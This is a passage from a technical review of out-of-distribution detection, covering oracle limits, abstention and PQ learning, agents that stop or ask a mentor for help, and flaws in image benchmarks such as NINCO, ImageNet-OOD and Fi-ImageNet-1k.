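A better estimate of the density of familiar inputs can even make detection worse. In one example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones a Gaussian with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A model with the correct mean of 0 gives an AUROC of 85.5%, because it also scores numbers far below 0 as unfamiliar. Moving the model's mean towards minus infinity makes its fit arbitrarily bad but raises the AUROC towards 92.1%, the best possible.

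The same conflict appeared in a Gaussian model of ImageNet features. Gradually replacing the estimated covariance with one that ignores how features vary worsened the model's fit to familiar data but improved detection of ImageNet-OOD images at every step.

Users must also decide which differences matter. Suppose the familiar data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat, with as many dogs as cats overall. A model of breed frequencies would rate each dog breed 100 times less probable than each cat breed. Someone who wants to detect other animals should model only the categories "dog" and "cat", but the pictures alone don't determine that choice.

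Li and colleagues recommend methods that at least try to estimate the probability that an input comes from another distribution, q. These methods need some assumption about q, so they face the same difficulty that Fang and colleagues describe in their theorems.

### How firm the oracle's limit is

Li and colleagues overstate their result when they call the oracle's error irreducible for any method that uses the same features, because their oracle is linear. Suppose two familiar classes have their features at −1 and +1 and all unfamiliar inputs lie at 0. Any linear score ranks one familiar class above the unfamiliar inputs and the other below them, so its AUROC is 50%, but the distance to the nearest class centre separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs perfectly.

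Whether this matters in practice depends on the features. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) trained a linear classifier and a small neural network to separate familiar from unfamiliar materials, using features from networks that predict physical properties such as refractive index. Across 264 settings, the two classifiers' AUROCs differed by only 2.3 points on average. For three of the five properties, neither classifier did better than chance, even when the materials differed substantially in chemical composition. The networks had apparently discarded information that their prediction task didn't require. Yu and colleagues note that these tests show only what such classifiers can extract from the features, not everything the features contain.

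The oracle also has access to only one layer. A network computes its last layer from earlier ones, so the earlier layers contain at least as much information about the input and may contain more. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) used this information in CLIP by averaging confidence scores computed at several layers. They chose the layers using only familiar pictures, taking the combination whose scores for those pictures were most concentrated.

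Combining layers reduced average FPR@95 from 85.1% to 74.8% on the near-OOD tests NINCO and SSB-hard, and raised AUROC from 68.1% to 75.7%. The last layer was usually still the best single layer. The gains depended on the network. On easier tests, FPR@95 for a larger CLIP network fell only from 37.16% to 37.09%, and transformers trained with labels, like two of the networks in the original oracle experiment, barely changed. Meza De la Jara and colleagues did not train an oracle on the combined layers, so we can't tell from their results how much of the supposedly irreducible error those layers could remove. Developers can still improve detection this way without unfamiliar examples, though the improved detector misses three-quarters of the unfamiliar pictures in the near-OOD tests.

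Balachandran reports a case in which a detector beat an oracle that used different features. With film reviews as the familiar data and news articles as the unfamiliar data, an oracle that used the network's responses to internal noise reached 91.8%. A Mahalanobis detector that used the network's ordinary features and no unfamiliar examples reached 94.0%.

A high oracle score doesn't prove that a detector should have flagged either of two collections, because an oracle measures whether they differ, and two familiar classes also differ. One document test counted memos as unfamiliar, although the network had trained on them and the detector's familiar sample included them. The oracle separated memos from other documents perfectly, while a detector scored 32.6%. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the same detector reached 91.1%.

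### Whether the source is the right target

A more basic objection is that users often don't need to know where an input came from. Guérin and colleagues propose "out-of-model-scope" detection, in which a monitor should reject inputs that the model gets wrong, whether or not they are familiar. In their experiments, ranking monitors by how well they detected unfamiliar inputs did not identify the best one for catching errors. Monitors also improved when the researchers removed misclassified pictures from the data used to define normal behaviour.

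*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) argues that standard tests penalise a detector for flagging familiar pictures that the classifier gets wrong. When those pictures were excluded, the classifier's own confidence performed about as well as recent detection scores. Some of the apparent progress over this baseline may therefore reflect how researchers count errors on familiar pictures.

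Others doubt that "the source" is well defined. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise the standard definition, which requires only a difference between distributions. Taken literally, it counts a collection of pictures with 51% cats as out-of-distribution if the original source had 50%, even though every picture could have come from that source. They instead distinguish four types: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. They worry that researchers who make progress on one type will believe they have made progress on all of them.

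*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) calls "out-of-distribution" a misnomer for many uses, because it is often unclear which distribution to check an input against. It proposes defining the term by whether users can rely on the model's predictions and uncertainty estimates. Under that definition, the same picture could be out-of-distribution for one training setup but not for another.

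The evidence from Li and colleagues matters less if a detector's job is to catch errors rather than unfamiliar inputs. Accepting an SNLI sentence pair is then harmless when BART labels it correctly. The same holds for many materials in the tests by Yu and colleagues, where the network predicted unfamiliar materials at least as accurately as familiar ones in 111 of the 264 settings. In the other 153, detectors tended to do better the more accuracy the network had lost. Li and colleagues partly agree, since they say that many users would prefer a model that copes with covariate shift to one that merely flags it.

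Dogs that a network confidently labels as trucks remain a problem whether the detector looks for unfamiliar inputs or for errors, because none of the network's available labels is correct. A monitor for errors also needs assumptions, since testing it on held-out pictures of familiar classes doesn't show how often it will catch mistakes on classes that nobody has collected.

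## The case for abstaining and asking for help

A system can avoid mistakes on unfamiliar inputs without identifying them as unfamiliar, by declining to answer whenever it might be wrong. Researchers call this abstention, or selective classification when the system is a classifier. The developer then promises only that the system will make few errors on the inputs it accepts.

C. K. Chow gave the classic rule for abstaining in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for abstaining. If the classifier's best answer is right with probability p, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the classifier should abstain when p is below 90%. The rule requires correct probabilities, which are hardest to get on unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues proved that ordinary ReLU networks become almost certain of their answers far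 from the training data.

El-Yaniv and Wiener's *On the Foundations of Noise-Free Selective Classification* (2010) studies a learner that considers every rule that fits its training data and answers only when all of them agree. This method doesn't need probabilities. If the correct rule is among those considered, the learner never gives a wrong answer, even on inputs from a new source.

But such a learner may rarely answer. Suppose the correct rule gives the label 1 to numbers inside some unknown interval and 0 to all others, and every training example has the label 0. Any new number could lie inside a tiny interval that fits between two training examples, so the rules that fit the data disagree about every new number. The learner therefore always abstains, even if it gets more training data of the same kind.

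### Allowing a few errors

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, relaxed the requirement of zero errors and gave the learner unlabelled test inputs. They call the resulting model PQ learning, after the training distribution P and the test distribution Q. The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled ones from Q, then outputs a classifier and a set of inputs to accept. With high probability, it must satisfy

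(share of P that it rejects) + (share of Q that it accepts and mislabels) ≤ ε.

P and Q can be any two distributions, but the correct labelling rule must be the same for both and belong to a known set of rules with a finite VC dimension. PQ learning therefore addresses covariate shift. It offers no guarantee for an airplane shown to a cat-and-dog classifier, because neither label is correct.

The learner can solve the interval problem by using the unlabelled test inputs. Given 1,000 examples from each distribution, it can reject every gap between neighbouring training examples that contains more than ten test inputs, and answer 0 everywhere else. The unknown interval fits inside a single gap, so the learner makes at most ten errors on the test inputs. If P and Q are the same, only about one gap in 2,000 contains more than ten test inputs, so the learner rejects very little. If a spammer finds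 one input that fools the classifier and submits it 500 times, the learner rejects the gap around it. A detector that scores one input at a time could miss every copy, because each looks normal by itself. Familiar data alone cannot support a guarantee of this kind, as Fang and colleagues showed for detection.

The general algorithm, Rejectron, first trains an ordinary classifier h. It then searches the set for another rule that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, counting only disagreements on inputs it has not yet rejected. It rejects every input on which the two disagree and repeats the search until it finds no such rule. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

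When the search ends, the inputs that are accepted but that h gets wrong make up at most a share ε of all test inputs. If they made up more, the correct rule would itself be an alternative that the search could have found. Rejectron also never rejects a training example, because the alternatives agree with h on all of them. Given enough data, it therefore rejects few new inputs from P.

### When the guarantee holds but is of little use

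Suppose the correct rule labels numbers below some unknown threshold t as 0 and the rest as 1. The training inputs are uniform from 0 to 0.4 and are all labeled 0, while the test inputs are uniform from 0 to 1. Rejectron might start with a classifier that always answers 0. A classifier with its threshold just above the largest training example fits the training data equally well but disagrees with the first classifier on about 60% of the test inputs. Rejectron rejects all of these inputs and stops.

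No other learner with the same guarantee could do much better. For numbers above 0.4, every answer of 0 is wrong when t is 0.4, and every answer of 1 is wrong when t is 1. Keeping errors to 1% in both cases limits a learner's answers above 0.4 to 2% of all test inputs, so it must abstain on at least 58%.

Goldwasser and colleagues bound this kind of loss. The share of Q that the learner rejects is at most the share of P that it rejects plus the total variation distance between P and Q. That distance is the largest difference between any region's probability under P and its probability under Q. Here it is 0.6, because the region above 0.4 has probability 0 under P and 0.6 under Q.

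The bound can be far too pessimistic. Suppose the training inputs still lie between 0 and 0.4, but their labels change from 0 to 1 at 0.2. Every threshold that fits the data is now close to 0.2, so the learner can confidently answer 1 for every input above 0.4. An OOD detector would correctly flag those inputs as outside the training range. Abstention is more useful here, provided the correct rule really is a threshold.

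PQ learning also needs a lot of data. When the rule to be learned is a single threshold, the formula in the main theorem requires about 1.2 million training examples and as many test inputs to guarantee, with 95% confidence, at most 2% errors and 1% rejections of training-like inputs. Halving these rates takes roughly four times as much data, and for some sets of rules no learner can avoid this growth. The error rate is also a share of all test inputs, not just accepted ones, so a learner that accepts only 2% of test inputs could get every answer wrong and still meet the 2% guarantee.

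Mislabelled data weaken the guarantee further. If even the best rule in the set is wrong on a share η of inputs, the combined rate of errors and rejections is, in the worst case, at least some multiple of √η. Ignoring the constant, 1% label noise could mean a combined rate of 10%.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified algorithm on handwriting by training a classifier on lower-case letters and then giving it a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. The system was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of the letters it rejected were capitals. They also warn that rejections can fall mostly on one group of people. If a system trained mainly on light-skinned faces keeps abstaining on dark-skinned ones, they would rather collect more varied data or not use machine learning at all.

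### How hard the computation is

In each round, Rejectron has to find the rule that best fits a set of partly contradictory labels. This is agnostic learning, which can be very slow even for simple sets of rules. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) proved that PQ learning requires only reliable learning, a weaker ability that tolerates noise while almost entirely avoiding one kind of error, such as false positives.

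Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, divides the inputs into slices by the label the classifier predicts. Within each slice, it trains further classifiers to recognise test inputs while hardly ever flagging training inputs, and it rejects whatever they flag. This closely resembles Blanchard and colleagues' proposal to train an OOD detector on an unlabelled mixture, but it uses a separate detector for each predicted label.

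The slices matter because there may be a rule that separates the training inputs from the new ones within each slice even when no rule separates them all at once. Suppose the rules are straight lines through the origin of a plane, with the label 1 on one side and 0 on the other. The training inputs are two opposite points, u and −u, and the test inputs also include v and −v. The labels of u and −u don't determine those of v and −v, so the learner should reject the new pair. No line through the origin has u and −u on one side and v and −v on the other, but within a slice the algorithm has to separate only one training point from one new point, which a line can do.

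PQ learning also requires reliable learning, so it is at least as hard. Kalai and Kanade give evidence that PQ learning is between ordinary and agnostic learning in difficulty. Conjunctions, which are rules that require several conditions to all hold, are easy to learn with ordinary learning. But an efficient PQ learner for conjunctions would also provide an efficient way to learn "or" combinations of them, which researchers had long been unable to find.

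### Accepting or rejecting a whole test set

A hospital that wants to use a classifier on a new group of patients may prefer one decision about the whole group. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) model this in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*. The learner again receives labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs, but it either rejects the entire test set or accepts it and outputs a classifier for all of it. With high probability, the learner must meet two requirements. If it accepts, the classifier's error rate on the test distribution must be at most ε, and if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it must accept.

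One of their algorithms compares the moments of the test inputs, which are averages of products of up to k coordinates, with their training values. If any moment differs too much, the algorithm rejects the test set. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels and uses the polynomial's sign as the classifier. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if moments of high enough degree match, two polynomials that nearly agree on the training distribution also nearly agree on the test distribution. The guarantee covers rules that polynomials can approximate closely from above and below.

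With d coordinates, the running time is about d raised to a multiple of k, which is manageable when k is small. The algorithms also assume that the training inputs follow a standard distribution, such as a Gaussian. Some sets of rules are much harder to learn in this model than in the ordinary one. For monotone rules, whose answer can change only from 0 to 1 as inputs increase, the exponent of the running time grows in proportion to d, compared with about √d in ordinary learning.

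In the threshold example, this learner has to reject the whole test set, including the 40% of inputs it could label correctly. It can also reject a test set because a small fraction of its inputs have changed. Suppose the training inputs are drawn from a standard Gaussian, so their squares average about 1, and the test inputs are drawn the same way except that 1% are replaced with 100. The squares of the test inputs then average about 101, so the set fails the moment test even though 99% of its inputs still come from the training distribution.

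In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) addressed this by removing outliers. Their algorithm looks for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the test inputs than under the training distribution. It then removes the region where that square exceeds a cut-off, chosen so that nearly all the test inputs there are outliers. In the example, the polynomial x is enough to reveal the problem, and a cut-off of 25 for x² removes the 1% and almost nothing else. The method gives learners that accept moderately shifted test sets. For several sets of rules, it also gives the first PQ learners whose running time doesn't grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, again for training inputs of a standard form.

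### Stopping partway through a task

A driving system's errors affect what it encounters next, so judging each input separately is not enough. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to sequences of actions. The learner sees an expert's situations and actions in a training environment, but only the expert's situations in the new one. For example, it might have dashcam footage and steering records from one city, but only the footage from another. It produces a policy for choosing actions and a rule for when to stop. The resulting system should rarely stop in the training environment, and in the new one it should do almost as well as the expert would until it stops.

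The algorithm, SeqRejectron, collects all the policies that match the expert's recorded actions and follows one of them. A few of the others serve as validators, and the system stops at the first situation where any validator would act differently.

A small number of validators is enough. Suppose nine validators and one further policy come from the same distribution. By symmetry, the chance that the further policy is the first of the ten to disagree with the system is at most one in ten. The expert's own policy can be that further policy, so the validators usually stop the system before its actions depart from the expert's. The argument holds for any task length and any number of policies. Running Rejectron separately at each of 100 steps would need about 10,000 times as much data, according to the bounds in the paper.

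This result assumes that the expert and the policies always act the same way in the same situation. When their actions are partly random, the number of labelled examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/ε³, so reducing ε from 10% to 1% takes at least 1,000 times as many.

Goel and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated lunar lander trained without wind and then exposed to a sideways wind. In each of 20 trials, the system had 30 recordings from each environment and handed control to the expert when the validators disagreed too much. With a well-chosen threshold, it almost never handed over control in calm conditions but reliably did so in the wind. The test used a simpler way of choosing validators than the one in the theorems.

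A system can stop before it makes a serious error and still leave the expert in a situation they can't recover from. Goel and colleagues therefore also bound the cost of the whole episode, including what happens after the expert takes over. But their guarantee depends on recordings of the expert in the new environment, so it doesn't cover conditions the expert has never faced.

### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

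In *Knows What It Knows* (2008), Li, Littman and Walsh considered a learner that must either predict accurately on each input or say "I don't know". When it says "I don't know", it sees the correct answer, but it may do this only a limited number of times. With a list of N possible rules and no noise, a learner that predicts only when the remaining rules agree asks at most N − 1 times, because each answer eliminates at least one rule. But Goldwasser and colleagues note that even intervals on a line are impossible to learn in such models, because someone who picks the inputs one at a time can keep choosing numbers that the learner is unsure about.

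Asking for help matters more when the learner cannot recover from a mistake. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that must choose between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot learn by trial and error because its first choice is permanent, so no method can guarantee a good choice without prior knowledge or help.

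Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe a deliberately pessimistic agent that can get help from a mentor. The agent assigns probabilities to a set of models of the world, which must include the true one. At each step, it considers the most probable models, adding them until their total probability exceeds a threshold, such as 95%. It judges each plan by the lowest expected reward the plan has under any of these models, and chooses the plan for which this is highest. The agent defers to the mentor if its own plan might earn nothing, and sometimes also when the mentor seems likely to do better.

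Consider an event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of explosion. The set includes a model that matches the real world until that event and predicts zero reward forever after. The agent's observations can't favor the true model over this one, because the two make identical predictions until the event occurs. As long as the agent still considers this model, any plan that causes the event is worth zero in the worst case, so the agent chooses another plan or defers. If the agent initially gives this model probability w, the chance that it ever causes the event for the first time is at most (1 − β)/w.

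The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it. But if w is one in a million, limiting the risk to 1% requires a β of 99.999999%. The agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of asking for help falls to zero, but the theorems don't establish how soon. The calculation is also intractable in general.

### How often an agent has to ask

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) count the agent's requests for help instead of using Bayesian calculation. In their model, each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the overall chance is the product of these chances over all T steps. They prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrinks toward zero as T grows, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly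 safe.

For example, the numbers from 0 to 1 can be divided into 10,000 sections, each with one safe action and one slightly risky one. The risky action is most dangerous in the middle of a section, where its risk is 1 in 20,000, and the risk falls to zero at the edges. An agent that asks for help 1,000 times in a million steps learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the others, and about half of its guesses are wrong. Each mistake carries a tiny risk, but there are so many that the agent's chance of getting through all million steps is about 1 in 77,000.

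A guarantee becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known set that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary way. The agent must also be able to carry advice over to similar situations. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the agent takes action a in situation x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action there. For any two situations, the assumption is

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′).

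The agent learns to predict the mentor's action and normally takes the predicted action. It asks for help if the mentor has never advised that action in a situation within distance ε of the current one. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions. The agent then makes few mistakes, and each one adds at most Lε to the risk. As T grows, both the total added risk and the share of steps on which it asks approach zero.

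They fall very slowly when it takes many numbers to describe a situation. In the 2025 version of the result, the share of steps with a request shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions. The table uses only this factor and ignores constants:

| Dimensions | Requests in a million steps | How many times longer the agent must run to halve the rate of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 16 |
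| 10 | 534,000 | 4.2 million |
| 100 | 934,000 | 6 × 10^60 |

A robot's camera images have far more than 100 dimensions, unless a network reduces them to a few useful features. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of examples could greatly reduce the number of requests for help.

The 2025 paper also covers agents that must earn reward while avoiding catastrophe. Many earlier guarantees compare an agent with a good policy only from the agent's current situation onwards. By that measure, an agent that has already caused an irreversible catastrophe counts as a success, because its later actions make no difference. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who started in the same place and acted independently. They prove that the average gap in reward per step shrinks to zero, as does the rate at which the agent asks for help.

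### What the helper has to know

This approach still depends on detection. Plaut and colleagues' agent must measure distances between situations perfectly, which they acknowledge is like having a perfect OOD detector. In their example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a measure based on size would wrongly treat them as alike. The agent would then follow old advice when it should have asked for help again.

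Abstention also requires a safe default, which is easy to arrange when nothing urgent depends on the answer. Goldwasser and colleagues mention a filter for offensive images that runs once a day and sends the images it rejects to people for inspection. A safe default is harder to arrange for a car in a blizzard. Goel and colleagues imagine that the car recognises the conditions as unfamiliar and pulls over, but pulling over on ice can also be dangerous. This difficulty doesn't arise in the models with a mentor, where help is assumed to arrive before the agent has to act. Frequent requests for help can also overload the people who answer them.

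The mentor may not know the answer either. A doctor who saw the first lung scans of patients with COVID-19 could have been as unprepared as a classifier trained on older scans. The guarantees compare the agent with the mentor, so if the mentor would cause a catastrophe 5% of the time, an agent that matches the mentor perfectly would too. Plaut and colleagues accept this, and suggest that it may be better not to build an application that has no mentor who is almost always safe.

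A mentor who can act safely may still be a poor judge of someone else's plan. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may avoid a complicated series of actions that would lead to disaster only because they would never think of it, and might not recognise the danger if an agent started to carry it out. Cohen and Hutter therefore rely on the mentor to demonstrate actions and on the agent's pessimism to keep it away from plans that nobody has tried.

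## Do the gains hold on harder and cleaner tests?

Most of the evidence that AI systems can measure how unfamiliar an input is comes from benchmarks. Scores on the popular ones are high. Fort and colleagues, for example, reached an AUROC of about 96% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) called these benchmarks saturated and warned that they could give a false impression of robustness. They trained an image generator to make pictures that look like the training data but cause an ensemble of classifiers to disagree about the label. The best detectors did consistently worse on these pictures than on the usual tests. But models that did well on one kind of test also did well on the other, so a benchmark can overstate how well detection works and still rank models sensibly.

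Later work found two flaws in the usual tests. Some of the "unfamiliar" pictures contain familiar objects, which makes detectors look worse than they are. Others differ from the familiar pictures in style as well as content, which can make detectors look better than they are.

### Familiar objects in the unfamiliar set

ImageNet's thousand classes cover so many everyday things that it is hard to collect pictures without any of them. *In or Out?* reports a manual check of 400 random pictures from each of the main sets used as unfamiliar data for ImageNet. Depending on the set, between 2.5% and 59.5% of the pictures showed an object from an ImageNet class. Sometimes a whole class in the set overlapped with an ImageNet class, such as hayfields with "hay". In other cases the object was there by chance, such as an airplane in a picture of the sky.

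Such pictures can make the better network score worse. One showed a flying fox, an unfamiliar animal, with oranges in the background. A Vision Transformer recognised the oranges, which are an ImageNet class, and its high confidence counted as a miss. A weaker network misclassified the flying fox as a squirrel monkey, but its low confidence counted as correctly detecting an unfamiliar picture.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* measures the effect of removing these pictures for EVA02, a large transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The table combines its results with the shares from the manual check. Each FPR@95 is the lowest among 21 detectors:

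| Unfamiliar set | Pictures with familiar objects | FPR@95, full set | FPR@95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places (scenery) | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

Across all eleven sets, cleaning lowered the average from 22.6% to 12.2%. The individual figures are rough because each cleaned sample has only 151 to 383 pictures.

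The figures for the full sets are hard to interpret. In the Species set, 57% of the pictures contain a familiar object, so a perfect detector that accepts 95% of familiar pictures would accept about 54% of the set. The best real detector accepted only 40.2%, which looks like a better score than a perfect detector's, but it got that score by rejecting many pictures that contain a familiar object. Whether those rejections are mistakes depends on the use. Someone who wants to identify animals would want the flying fox flagged even though the picture also contains oranges.

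To avoid the problem, *In or Out?* introduced NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), a set of 5,879 individually inspected pictures in 64 classes. Results on it vary widely by class. The best detector in the original tests, a Vision Transformer with the Mahalanobis distance, wrongly accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it often confused with sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which it confused with bagels. A similar network trained with ImageNet-21k labels identified 92% of the fur seals correctly, so it is possible to tell them apart from sea lions.

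### Differences of style

A detector may separate two image collections by style alone, as it could with sharp ImageNet pictures and blurry CIFAR ones. The ImageNet-OOD dataset reduces this risk by taking its 31,807 pictures from 637 other classes in ImageNet-21k, which was collected the same way as ImageNet. It excludes living things, whose categories overlap inconsistently, and pairs such as violin and viola that people can't reliably distinguish in a photograph.

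*ImageNet-OOD* compares nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet. The table gives average AUROC for four of them. ViM combines features with logits, and ASH-B reshapes the network's activations before computing a score. In the last column, sketches of familiar classes count as familiar and ImageNet-OOD pictures as unfamiliar:

| Detector | OpenImage-O (different collection) | ImageNet-OOD (same collection) | Sketches against ImageNet-OOD |
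|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 84.6% | 79.8% | 46.4% |
| Largest logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 41.0% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 31.8% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 41.8% |

On OpenImage-O, the newer scores beat plain confidence by three to six points. On ImageNet-OOD, the best of the nine detectors beats it by only 0.9 points. Image style may help explain the smaller lead. In the last column, all four detectors tend to rate a sketch of a familiar object as less familiar than a photograph of a new one, and the newer scores do so more strongly than confidence. But the two sets of new classes also differ in content, so style may not explain the whole drop.

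Two smaller experiments support the explanation. In one, zooming in on a picture of an ostrich lowered the classifier's confidence only from nearly 100% to 98%. But ViM rated the original picture as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD pictures, and the zoomed version as more familiar than only 61.6% of them. In the other experiment, researchers gave pictures to networks with random weights. The detectors still tended to flag blurred pictures and accept noisy ones, while their performance on ImageNet-OOD stayed near chance. Some scores therefore depend on an image's appearance even when the network has learned nothing.

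Better networks have improved detection more than better detection scores have. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* reports that the best of 21 detectors misses 64.1% of ImageNet-OOD on a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, but 18.8% on EVA02. Part of this gain may come from pretraining on the ImageNet-OOD classes, as Li and colleagues' comparison suggested. *In or Out?* looked for such an effect on NINCO and found no substantial difference in how much pretraining helped between classes that overlap with ImageNet-21k and classes that don't.

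### Whether any detector wins consistently

In 2021, Tajwar and colleagues compared three detectors (confidence, ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance) on 16 pairs of datasets and found that none was inherently better than the others. Zhang and colleagues later compared many more methods with OpenOOD v1.5 and also found that no single method was best on every task.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tried to find a pattern in these reversals. They tested 22 detection scores on convolutional networks trained from scratch in three ways and on fine-tuned transformers, using four small-image datasets as familiar data. They grouped the unfamiliar data into near, middle and far by its distance from the familiar data in CLIP's feature space, and looked for the scores statistically tied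 with the best one.

On the convolutional networks, energy and the largest logit performed best most consistently for near data, while scores that measure where the features lie relative to the classes did better for far data. On the transformers, most of the best scores measured how badly a simplified version of the features reproduces the original. The best score for one network could therefore easily be the wrong choice for another.

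They then trained a model to predict a shortlist of good detectors from the geometry of a network's features, including how tightly each class clusters. The model needs no unfamiliar data to make predictions for a new network. When they trained it on one convolutional design and applied it to another, the best detector on the shortlist came much closer to the best of all 22 than any fixed choice did. That comparison favours the shortlist because it contains about eight detectors and is judged by its best member. On an error measure where zero means matching the best detector, the predicted shortlists scored 0.93 for near data and 0.50 for far data, compared with 1.46 and 1.43 for random shortlists of the same size. On 47 ImageNet networks, however, random shortlists did about as well as predicted ones. The developer would also still have to choose one detector from the list.

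The ranking also depends on what the pictures show. Krumpl and colleagues tested 22 detectors on ICONIC-444, their collection of 3.1 million pictures from a sorting machine. Methods that reshape activations, such as ASH and SCALE, lead on OpenOOD's ImageNet tests but did poorly on ICONIC-444. SCALE missed 61% of near-OOD objects on average, compared with 36% for GRAM, which examines activation patterns in many layers. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that pictures with a uniform background produce tight clusters of features, which suit detectors based on distances and other statistics. In the task with the largest number of familiar classes (324 foods), the reshaping methods began to overtake several of the distance-based ones.

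For large ImageNet networks, *In or Out?* found that the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts an input's distance to the training data as a whole, was one of very few scores that beat confidence fairly consistently on NINCO. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, a version of this score with normalised features beat confidence on all eight networks in the main comparison, by 2 to 16 points of FPR@95. The relative Mahalanobis distance is therefore a reasonable first choice for such networks. These results don't extend to small networks, where Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the ordinary Mahalanobis distance with normalised features rarely ranked among the best scores.

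### The hardest recent tests

The images in the Fi-ImageNet-1k set come from ImageNet. An earlier project had relabelled all 50,000 of ImageNet's validation pictures and failed to assign 2,597 of them to any of the thousand classes. Annotators re-examined these using reverse image search and descriptions from a language model. They judged that 962 showed one of the thousand classes and that 980 were too ambiguous to label. The remaining 655 images showed something identifiable from outside the thousand classes, and they cover 522 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which ImageNet labels as an electric ray.

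The pictures went through the same collection process as the familiar ones, so style should be little help in telling them apart. The best result for a supervised classifier was an FPR@95 of 64.4%, with features from DINOv3-7B and the normalised relative Mahalanobis distance. EVA02, which missed 16.9% of NINCO, missed 65.0% of these pictures. Even with only 655 pictures, the standard error of these rates is at most two percentage points, too small to explain the difference.

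Models that match pictures with text did better when they were also given names for things outside the familiar classes, an approach Fort and colleagues tried with CLIP. The best of these models, SigLIP2-g, missed 71.8% of the pictures when it had only the familiar names. When a language model supplied 20 names of visually similar things for each familiar class, the miss rate fell to 51.3%. Adding names from a dictionary brought it to 51.2%, the lowest of any usable combination. With the true names of the 522 unfamiliar classes, the miss rate was 6.0%. The model's features therefore contain most of the distinctions needed, but using them requires knowing roughly what unfamiliar things will appear.

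Matching pictures to text can fail on specialised pictures, even for the familiar classes. Krumpl and colleagues had a CLIP model classify pictures of seven kinds of almond product by matching them to the products' names. It was right 20% of the time, or 35% after they improved the wording, while a small network trained on the pictures reached 96%. Two detectors based on CLIP's confidence had an average AUROC of about 28%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so they usually rated unfamiliar objects as more familiar than almonds. A third method, which learned from a few almond pictures, reached 76%. These tests covered one CLIP model on one task, and none of the methods used names for unfamiliar objects. Broad pretraining therefore doesn't guarantee a useful detector in a specialised field, although ImageNet pretraining helped most conventional detectors in earlier tests on the same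 almonds.

Krumpl and colleagues also argue that the usual 5% false-alarm rate is too lenient, because a food sorter would throw away one good item in twenty. At a 1% false-alarm rate, GRAM's average miss rate rose from 36% to 55% for other foods and from 20% to 37% for objects such as glass and stones. It still caught every picture from ImageNet and other unrelated collections.

### Hard cases and average cases

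Defenders of current detectors can reply that the Fi-ImageNet-1k pictures are a biased sample. Each had passed a human check as an example of a familiar class, so the set consists of things that people mistook for something else. These pictures make up only 1.3% of the validation set. Whether they count as out-of-distribution also depends on the definition. They show unfamiliar things, but they came from the same source as the training data, which presumably contain similar mistakes, so a detector meant to flag only pictures from a new source would be right to accept them.

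The reply is right about the average miss rate, since a 65% miss rate on these pictures doesn't mean that a detector misses 65% of what a user might submit. But the annotators classed 297 of the 655 pictures as ordinary cases, not fine-grained ones, so the set isn't all close relatives of familiar classes. When eight text-matching models used only the names of familiar classes, one standard confidence score missed an average of 76% of the ordinary pictures and 83% of the fine-grained ones.

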